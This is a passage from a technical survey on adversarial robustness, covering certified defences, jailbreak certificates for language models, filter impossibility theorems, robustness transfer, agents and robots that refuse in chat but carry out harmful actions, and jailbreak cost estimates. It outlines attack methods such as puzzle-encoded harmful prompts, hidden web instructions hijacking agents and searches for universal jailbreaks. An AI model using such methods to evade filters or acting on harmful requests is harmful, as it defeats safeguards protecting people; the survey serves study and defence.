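At 8/255, the standard network's robust accuracy is almost exactly known. The adversarially trained leader on *RobustBench* has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Weak verification can't explain the gap in robust accuracy, because the verifier left so few images undecided. By far the more likely explanation is that training for certificates produces a much less robust network that happens to be easy to analyse. Otherwise, the *RobustBench* attacks would have to overestimate the leader's robust accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points.

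Ranking networks by certified accuracy can also mislead. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the standard one has higher certified accuracy, but the wide one has a higher upper bound on robust accuracy and may be more robust.

Recent gains have been small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improved the best certified accuracy for the common type of network by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a specialised Lipschitz network still does better, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in that setting. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues suggested there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and ease of certification. The results in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only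 current training methods, but those methods still lose a lot of accuracy.

### Why a valid certificate may not bring security

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set with known labels. A system in use receives images without labels, and a certificate then shows only that nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a certificate for all of them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that an adversarial image can have a certificate too. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat by more than its certified radius and the classifier confidently answers "dog", the altered picture can get a certificate for "dog".

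Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where not to search, so they would show the radii only to trusted users. They think today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security", particularly if a company drops other precautions because of them. Mangal and colleagues see more value in certification, because it ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. This helps a developer comparing classifiers on labelled images, because no future attack within the budget can push the result below the certified figure. It is much less help to an operator deciding whether to trust a single incoming image.

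The budget also has to cover the changes an attacker can make, and an l2 certificate usually gives no protection against rotation or cropping. A good average doesn't mean that every image is well protected, since the canaries that Jung and Szyller planted had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images.

### Certificates for language models

Anyone who certifies a language model must first choose a limit on changes to the text and a test for harm, since neither has an agreed definition. SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. If each altered copy fails as a jailbreak with probability α, then according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* the defence holds with probability

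$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, that is 99.4% if α is 0.8 but only 37% if α is 0.4. The certificate calculates α by assuming that the attack always fails once at least k of its characters change. This is plausible for strings of gibberish tuned by gradient search, but a request in plain English can survive a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds and that attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that an attack with at least k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The new bounds rely on data from two known kinds of attack, so they don't guarantee protection against an attack that tolerates typing errors better.

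Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, assume the attacker can change only a limited number of positions in the prompt. Their system makes many copies of the prompt, deletes random parts of each, and combines the results. In a simplified case decided by majority vote, a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps ten at random, and the attacker changes five. About 58% of copies contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can influence at most 42% of the votes. If more than 92% of the copies led to a refusal before the change, a majority is guaranteed to do so afterwards.

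In tests on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result applies only to the attacks tested, whereas the certificate covers every attack that changes few enough positions in a given prompt. The certificate does not cover attacks that rewrite the whole request.

Conversations are harder to certify because small risks accumulate. If a model has at least a 0.95 probability of staying safe in each turn, the guarantee falls to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after 20. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, obtain better bounds by grouping similar states of a conversation and treating moves between groups separately. For GPT-4o, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 0.55 after five turns, so almost half of five-turn conversations could still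 become unsafe. The bound was 0.32 after ten turns. For a Llama 2 model, it was 0.02 after 20 turns.

The conditions are also narrow. The attacker may make at most five character edits to each reference message, and harm is defined by a list of keywords and refusal phrases. The theorem requires a bound that holds in every safe state against every permitted attacker, but Liu and colleagues estimated the quantities it needs from 100 samples per group, so the resulting numbers are closer to statistical estimates than to proofs. When they tested an attack that escalates gradually from harmless requests, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations, well above the bound. The theorem doesn't cover that attack, because it isn't limited to small edits, so a stronger attack of the same kind could push the safety rate below the bound without contradicting the theorem.

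Verifiers can give firmer proofs for a very small filter. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses classifiers with about 4,000 weights, which could screen messages to a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box around a sentence and its known paraphrases. But a new paraphrase may land outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

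### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several theorems show that perfect robustness or perfect filtering is impossible under certain conditions. *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026) summarises one by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić about networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that for any fixed architecture of this kind, there is a training set on which no network with that architecture can be both accurate and stable. A larger network can be both on the same data. Many deployed classifiers have a fixed architecture of this kind, but the theorem relies on a specially constructed training set, and nothing shows that photographs or road signs resemble it. Developers can also choose a larger network. The theorem rules out a single architecture that can be accurate and stable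 on every training set, but it doesn't explain why current classifiers are fragile.

Ball and colleagues proved that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a code that anyone can create quickly but that takes a long computation to solve. A harmless request can be worded in many ways, and an attacker can choose the wording so that it encodes a puzzle containing harmful instructions. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instructions, but a much faster filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

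The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which is a common but unproved assumption in cryptography.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Deployed filters usually do, because a filter as large as the model would be expensive.
- The filter can't inspect the model's weights. That holds for an outside supplier, but a developer can examine its own model.
- The model decodes such puzzles and follows what they contain. Ball and colleagues constructed one that does, and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. Nobody has shown that a deployed model does this unprompted.

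Two further versions defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for a feasible computation. Both assume the model has a cryptographic key that lets attackers send it concealed instructions, so these versions describe a sabotaged model better than an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues proved that, for some model and some standard of harm, no efficient output filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result concerns harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It doesn't rule out a filter that catches a slur or a known password.

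*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) examines when a filter could make no mistakes, however long it runs. If a model can produce every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all others exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no algorithm can determine this for every program. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

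Deployed models don't meet the assumption about every finite string, because they have a maximum output length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible answers. A finite table could in principle list the correct verdict for each, though nobody could build it. The practical obstacle is therefore the amount of computation needed, which the theorem doesn't address. Amer and colleagues also stress that their result sets no minimum average error rate, so a filter that makes infinitely many mistakes in theory could still make almost none in ordinary use.

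Amer and colleagues' mathematical results are more encouraging for agents, because a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor doesn't have to predict whether a program will delete a file, because it can block the deletion when the program attempts it. For rules that depend on the meaning or effect of a text, they recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified use and attacker, instead of demanding that the system never produce a forbidden output.

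## Transfer of robustness from one task to another

A certificate or an attack test covers one model on one task, but developers rarely train a model from scratch for each task. They usually take a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it with a much smaller dataset of their own. Adversarial training multiplies the cost of training, so developers would save a lot if they could make a model robust once, on a source task, and keep that robustness on each target task. To find out whether it has carried over, a tester attacks the adapted model on the target task. (Resistance to unfamiliar attacks on the same task is a separate matter, as are attacks that carry over between models.)

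### Three ways to adapt a robust model

An image classifier consists of an encoder g, which turns a picture into a list of features, and an output layer h, which turns the features into a score for each label. A developer can adapt the classifier h(g(x)) in three ways:

- With a frozen encoder, the developer leaves g alone and trains a new h.
- In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer trains both parts on unaltered images from the target task.
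- In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer trains on attacked images from the target task.

Only the first two methods show whether robustness carries over, and only if the developer trains without attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning teaches robustness on the target task, so a good result shows at most that the source model helped. Studies that freeze the encoder but train the new output layer on attacked images make it hard to separate transferred robustness from robustness learned on the target task.

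There is a simple reason why a frozen encoder might keep its robustness. Suppose no change within the budget can move an image's features by more than a distance δ. Let m be the right label's lead over a rival label, and w the difference between the output layer's weights for the two. The attacker can cut the lead by at most ‖w‖δ, so the rival can't win if

$$m>\|w\|\,\delta.$$

Nern and colleagues (2023) proved bounds of this kind for linear output layers. The argument applies to any target task but may guarantee little. An encoder that is stable on holiday photographs may be less stable on satellite images, which raises δ, and features poorly suited to the new task produce small leads. With δ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, the bound guarantees that an image with a lead of 1.2 is safe, but gives no guarantee for one with a lead of 0.8.

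Ordinary fine-tuning lacks even this protection. It rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so the network may go back to using weak features that an attacker can easily reverse.

Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2019 that a robust network can keep some of its robustness when developers adapt it without further adversarial training. A well-known 2020 study by Salman and colleagues measured something else. They found that robust ImageNet models often reached higher ordinary accuracy on new tasks than non-robust ones did, which says nothing about how the adapted models fare under attack. Later work found that high robustness on the target task still required adversarial fine-tuning, according to Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*

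### What a robust starting point is worth

Developers who have to fine-tune adversarially anyway need to know how much a robust source model still helps. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained encoders, five of them adversarially trained on ImageNet, on six small image datasets. Every configuration was fine-tuned on images attacked with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The tests covered unaltered images, attacks in three norms, and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow.

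Robust encoders took the top three places both when the encoder stayed frozen and when training lasted only five epochs (passes through the data), although they made up only an eighth of those tested. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust encoder ranked ninth out of 80 configurations, and an ordinary convolutional network ranked first. That network averaged 66% accuracy over all the datasets and tests, while the best results with a frozen encoder and with five epochs of training were about 43% and 41%. Starting from a robust encoder therefore helped most when training was limited. The comparison isn't entirely fair to robust encoders, because the top-ranked network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset than the one used for the robust encoders.

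Adversarial fine-tuning can also fail badly when it starts from an ordinary model. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned six ordinary models on five datasets. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, a vision transformer trained to identify aircraft types reached only 6.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 2.8% under attack. Using attacks from the first epoch delayed the models' learning of the new task. Validation accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 on an easy dataset of varied objects and after epoch 30 on aircraft, and longer delays were associated with worse final results.

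Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, starts with a budget of zero and later raises it steadily to the full value. With this schedule, the vision transformer reached 58.6% ordinary and 13.2% robust accuracy on aircraft. On car models, another network's ordinary accuracy rose from 2.8% to 90.9%, and its robust accuracy from 1.6% to 74.1%. Ordinary accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but robust accuracy at the full budget fell in nine, by up to 5.3 percentage points.

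Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a measure they call expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target ε. With ρ(t) for robust accuracy at budget t, it is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\rho(t)\,dt.$$

Scheduling improved expected robustness in all 30 cases. However, this measure is an average that includes ordinary accuracy and accuracy under tiny changes. On dog breeds, one network's expected robustness rose from 37.7% to 41.1% while its robust accuracy at the full budget fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. Robust accuracy at the full budget is the more relevant measure for a developer who expects attackers to use all of it.

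Generating the attacks takes most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning. In one example from Zhao and Bagchi, ordinary fine-tuning took 2.26 hours for a whole network and 0.71 hours for the output layer alone. With a seven-step attack on each image, the times rose to 13.50 and 11.98 hours, so training only the output layer saved little time.

Zhao and Bagchi replaced the seven steps with a single large one. This is risky when training from scratch, because the network can suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Starting from a robust model prevented that failure at the usual perturbation budgets. The change cut training time to about a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 percentage points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Their main comparisons used a ten-step attack and reported the epoch that scored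 best on the test images, so AutoAttack would probably give lower absolute figures.

The same study gives a reason to leave a robust encoder mostly unchanged. After one-step training at 8/255 on Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, the fully fine-tuned network had 77.9% ordinary and 50.1% robust accuracy. Training only the output layer gave 86.7% and 52.2%, and training small layers added inside the encoder gave 86.9% and 56.9%. Full fine-tuning performed best in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, but most of the encoders there were not robust before fine-tuning.

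### One defence for many tasks

In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) aim for a defence that a developer tunes once and reuses on many tasks. The threat is an attacker who downloads a public encoder and computes input changes that disrupt its features, without knowing what users will build on it. The defence combines two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third encoder trained only on unaltered local data, and relies on whichever branch is more confident. Lei and colleagues report improvements of up to 73.86% in robustness and 29.20% in ordinary accuracy.

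Those maximums are a poor guide to transfer. In the main comparison of ordinary accuracy, the dataset used for adversarial tuning was also the target dataset. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the largest average gain was from 66.4% to 94.6%, on photographs of house numbers. The new system in that test included an encoder trained on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.2 points. The threat model also has the attacker start from the public encoder. An attacker with access to the whole system could try to make the wrong branch confident, and adaptive attacks of that sort defeated many earlier detectors.

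In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ordinary ImageNet models on unaltered images and then attacked them. The original models had no robustness to carry over, so the study doesn't test transfer, despite its title. The results also suggest that the many-step attack was failing. On handwritten digits, one network kept at least 69.6% accuracy under that attack but fell to 10.2% under a single-step attack. For another network, random noise reduced accuracy more than the many-step attack did. Athalye and colleagues listed both patterns as warning signs of masked gradients.

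### A defence carried between robot tasks

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing transfer itself. It studies vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An attacker can make the robot fail by placing a printed patch in view of a camera.

The policies came in four versions, each trained on a different suite of ten simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the visual encoder of the policy for one suite, called Spatial, and recorded how every weight changed. They then added the same changes to the encoder of a policy trained on another suite:

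$$\theta_{\text{target}}'=\theta_{\text{target}}+\big(\theta_{\text{source}}^{\text{robust}}-\theta_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Adding the changes makes sense because all the encoders started from the same weights, so a given weight has much the same role in each. The target policy needs no adversarial training of its own. To strengthen the defence, the team combined the changes learned on two suites. These were nearly perpendicular, so their plain average was too short and protected less well than the Spatial changes alone. Scaling the average by a factor of about 1.35, to the typical length of the originals, worked much better, but doubling it made the policies worse again.

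The table shows how often robots completed tasks from two held-out suites, Goal and Long, while patches attacked both cameras. Without any attack, the undefended policies succeeded 97.2% of the time on Goal and 93.2% on Long.

| Defence | Goal, original patches | Goal, re-optimised patches | Long, original patches | Long, re-optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
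| Learned on Spatial | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Learned on two other suites | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on the target suite | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The rises from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long come from a static test, which used patches optimised against the undefended policies. When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against each defended policy, with the same amount of computation, the Spatial defence kept 50 of its 65 points of improvement on Goal but only 25 of 59 on Long. Even these figures may be too high, because the team optimised the patch for each camera separately before applying both, and an attacker who optimised them together might do better.

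Robustness did carry over, since the transferred defence still beat no defence by a wide margin. Transfer was not the main weakness, because the score for adversarial fine-tuning on the Long suite itself fell from 85.2% to 43.8% under the new patches, a larger drop than for either transferred defence. Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit of direct training through transfer, but their defences were also vulnerable to the new patches.

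The transferred defences also had the source defence's weaknesses. On an older policy, a combined defence trained against the patch attack above raised success on Goal from 0% to 59.2% under that attack, but only to 2.0% under an attack that disrupts the policy's attention. Training directly on Goal gave 60.4% and 2.8%. When the source defence used a different training method that covered both attacks, the transferred version reached 72.4% and 71.8%.

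On a real robot arm with printed patches in view, using changes from one other task raised average success over four tasks modestly, from 20.3% without a defence to 27.5%. Changes from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%, and direct training raised it to 48.5%. These patches were also not re-optimised against the defended policies.

### A theorem about robust pretraining

Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that robustness can carry over perfectly in an idealised setting. The model adapts by in-context learning, in which it reads labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies a further item without changing its weights. The attacker may change only the item to classify, not the labelled examples.

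Every task has two classes, whose inputs form two bell-shaped clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The clouds have the same shape in all tasks but a different random orientation. Suppose that, in the clouds' own coordinates, feature i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ, and the features vary independently. The best classifier under attack then gives each feature the weight

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

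where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Take one feature with mean 2 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. With τ = 0 their weights are 2 and 20, so on average both add the same amount to the score (2 × 2 and 20 × 0.2). An attacker who can move the input by a distance of about 1 easily reverses the second feature. The right τ for that budget is about 1, which changes the weights to 1 and 0.2, and the classifier then relies almost entirely on the first feature.

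The value of τ depends only on the budget and the shape of the clouds, which never change between tasks. Adversarial pretraining can therefore learn it once, and the examples have to reveal only the orientation. Kumano proves that after T pretraining tasks, with N examples per task, the model's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{N}.$$

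The bound holds with any chosen probability below 1, and its constant depends on that probability. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap no matter how many tasks and examples it uses, except in the simplest version of the problem.

Real tasks differ in more than orientation. Recognising tumours and road signs involves different features with different amounts of noise, so a defence that suits one task may not suit the other. Kumano also assumes a simplified transformer with linear attention, enough layers for the complexity of the data, and training that finds the best possible weights. Kumano does not state the size of the constant in the bound. One simulation used 40,000 pretraining tasks and 100,000 examples per task, far more examples than a developer would normally put in a prompt.

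Kumano also ran a small test of standard attention on photographs, using new classes at test time. Each task was a choice between two classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% robust accuracy, so 52.8% is only slightly better. The result on Caltech-256 was stronger, with robust accuracy rising from 23.8% to 62.4% and ordinary accuracy falling by 3.4 points. Nobody has yet shown that the theorem's mechanism works at the scale of today's large pretrained models.

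### From refusing in chat to refusing to act

For language models, the source task is usually chat. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in chat, then give it tools and hope it will also refuse to carry out such requests. Most of the tests below use plain requests or light pressure, so an attacker would have little need for a jailbreak against a model that fails them.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, expanded to 440 variants. Each requires several tool calls. Leading models of the time completed many of them without a jailbreak, which the researchers took as a sign that safety training might not fully transfer to agents. But a jailbreak template designed for chatbots worked on agents after minor changes.

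To measure transfer, a tester has to put the same request to a model in both settings. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this with five downloadable models and requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. It used fixed rules instead of a judge to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example because they asked for protected patient data. The third column of the table counts only requests that the model had refused in chat, so a model can't look better or worse simply because it refuses more or less often. The last column gives the same measure for prompts with explicit safety reminders.

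| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's low figure reflects how rarely it used tools rather than better judgment. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. For harmless requests, it used tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools while the chat versions didn't, so the wording may account for part of the gap between them.

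Gupta and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" for each model, the difference between its average internal activations for harmful and harmless chat requests. Activity along this direction fell in four of the five models when tools were available, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring activity to its chat level stopped 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Of the calls that remained, 80% to 96% were unsafe. A weakened refusal signal is therefore part of the explanation, but strengthening it mainly reduces how often a model calls tools and does little to make the remaining calls safer.

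*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found this split in larger commercial models. All six it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. Some of those models may have fetched sensitive records, recognised them as sensitive and then declined to pass them on. That is better than leaking the records, but a refusal after the call is too late when the call itself does the harm, as with a payment.

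### Robots and images

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven leading models by giving them control of a two-armed robot, mostly in simulation. The models received five instructions, including to put a can of compressed air on a burner and to pour bleach and ammonia into one cup. They refused 73% of the time when asked in text how to do these things, 25% when they wrote a program to control the robot, and 19% when they saw camera images and moved the grippers directly. On the real robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of the trials on the real robot.

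To test whether models comply because they don't recognise the object, Sun and colleagues added the objects' names to the robot's instructions, but refusals stayed at 18%. With the same list of names, models that only had to describe their plan as a robot refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples, while models controlling the grippers never refused it. Recognition still mattered on the real robot, where the most common failure was misidentifying the object. In other trials, a model read both chemical labels correctly and still started pouring.

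Refusal rates didn't fall on every task when models controlled a robot instead of answering in text. Two Claude models always explained in text how to stab a doll, but models controlling a robot refused that task more than any other, often because they thought the doll might be a real child. The overall rates depend heavily on which tasks were chosen, since there were five, each with one wording.

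Sun and colleagues cite MM-SafetyBench, a 2023 benchmark, as earlier evidence that refusals learned from text can fail on image inputs. In their own robot experiment, however, most of the drop had already occurred when models wrote programs without seeing any images. Moving from describing an action to performing it appears to have mattered more than moving from text to images.

### Other languages

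Safety training is mostly in English, and refusals carry over unevenly to languages with little training data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal refusal signal for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of language and model, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English. A weak signal doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, because the model may misunderstand the request or answer it badly.

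The study concludes that the models represent harmful concepts without connecting them to their safety mechanisms. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages and three small models, attributes the failures to how models act on what they represent. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that a refusal direction taken from a language with good safety training can control refusals in many others, whereas one taken from a badly protected language fails everywhere. These findings are compatible because a model that doesn't refuse a harmful request in Hausa can still be made to refuse by adding the English refusal direction.

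### Conditions that favour transfer

Robustness transfers better when the source and target are similar. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only training didn't ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, but that safety carried over better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Kumano's theorem covers the extreme case, where the tasks share everything that determines the right defence. The robot policies shared a simulator, their starting weights and the attack, and the borrowed defence failed against a kind of attack its source had not covered.

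Changing the robust model as little as possible also helps, provided its features suit the new task. If they don't, a developer with enough data and computing power may do better by adversarially fine-tuning a strong ordinary model.

Training agents to refuse harmful requests may have to include examples of actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested this by training language models to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then giving them tools and 296 new harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to decisions about calling tools, without a measured loss on harmless requests. Other runs were inconclusive, and each used a single random seed. The study proposes comparing training on text refusals, on tool decisions and on both, with equal budgets, to test whether examples of declined actions add anything that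 more text refusals can't.

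## From test results to an estimate of risk in use

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to use test results to estimate how much harm to expect. That estimate depends on how many attempts people will make, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. Attack tests measure only the likelihood of success, and usually for an attacker who stops after a fixed number of tries.

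### From ten attempts to a hundred

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A 99% resistance rate therefore offers little protection against someone prepared to spend a day trying. Attempts can also multiply without further work by the attacker. An instruction hidden on a web page is tried again on each agent that visits, so at a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 visits would produce ten hijacked agents on average.

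Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, the late-2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the rate p for a single attempt is

$$p=1-0.5^{1/10}\approx 6.7\%.$$

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt independently has a 6.7% chance of success against any target, an attacker succeeds 50% of the time with ten attempts and 99.9% of the time with 100. If attempts always succeed against half the targets and never against the other half, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time with either ten attempts or 100. The success rate at ten attempts therefore doesn't determine the rate at 100. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 lie between these two cases. Attackers also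 learn from each reply, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

The figure of one half is also narrower than it sounds, because it comes from prompt-injection rates that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Those rates are for hijacked agents, so they are weak evidence of how easily someone could get weapons instructions from a chatbot. Several models from 2026 have since scored below 6% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test.

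### What an attack costs

Two models can have the same attack success rate even if one is much harder to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a hypothetical model that writes a defamatory article at the first request with another that refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. After ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. In classical security, the effort needed to break a system is called the work factor. The paper measures it as the amount of computation an attack uses.

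They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Within ten attempts, ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% to the largest, which looks like almost no difference. Reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the largest, and 20 times as much with a gradient-based attack. But the largest model has about 14 times as many weights as the smallest, so each step of the gradient attack needs roughly 14 times as much computation. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore reflects the cost of running a bigger model, and the attack needed only slightly more steps. (The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which missed many harmful answers in Bin Safi's tests.)

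Testers also measure the queries, money and hours of expert work that an attack takes. All of these depend heavily on whether one attack works on many requests. If a harmful project needs 100 forbidden answers and each takes an hour to extract, the safeguards add 100 hours to the attacker's work. A universal jailbreak might take seven hours to find, after which the other answers would take almost no time.

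Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by randomly searching combinations of known techniques. They assumed an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 requests. They multiplied the price of a query by the number of queries per combination and the number of combinations the attacker has to try, then corrected for jailbreaks that are nearly identical. The estimated cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two models above $14,200, if one exists.

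These prices depend heavily on what the testers assume about the attacker. For Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, the estimate is $102 with the quick first screen and $719 without it, while the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. The attacker's skill matters even more. Of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 (77%) assembled by an experienced red-teamer.

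Some attackers could succeed for less than $14,200. That figure applies to a random search through fixed attacks, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, an expert who needed seven hours would cost $1,400.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and they extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

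| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026, before launch | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) probably describes the same test. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar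 ones. These findings are compatible with the leaderboard's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol, because Timm and colleagues tested it with known techniques and no adaptive search.

The two tests covered different kinds of misuse, so the fall from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got worse. Companies have put most effort into blocking biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the head of the institute's red team said that some less protected requests took about ten minutes to jailbreak. The time also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across companies' latest models.

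Each entry in the table also comes from a single search, and the length of a search depends heavily on luck. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, one result of seven hours is compatible with a true average from about two hours to more than 270. The improvement between the first two systems is harder to explain by luck, because if both had the same true average, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

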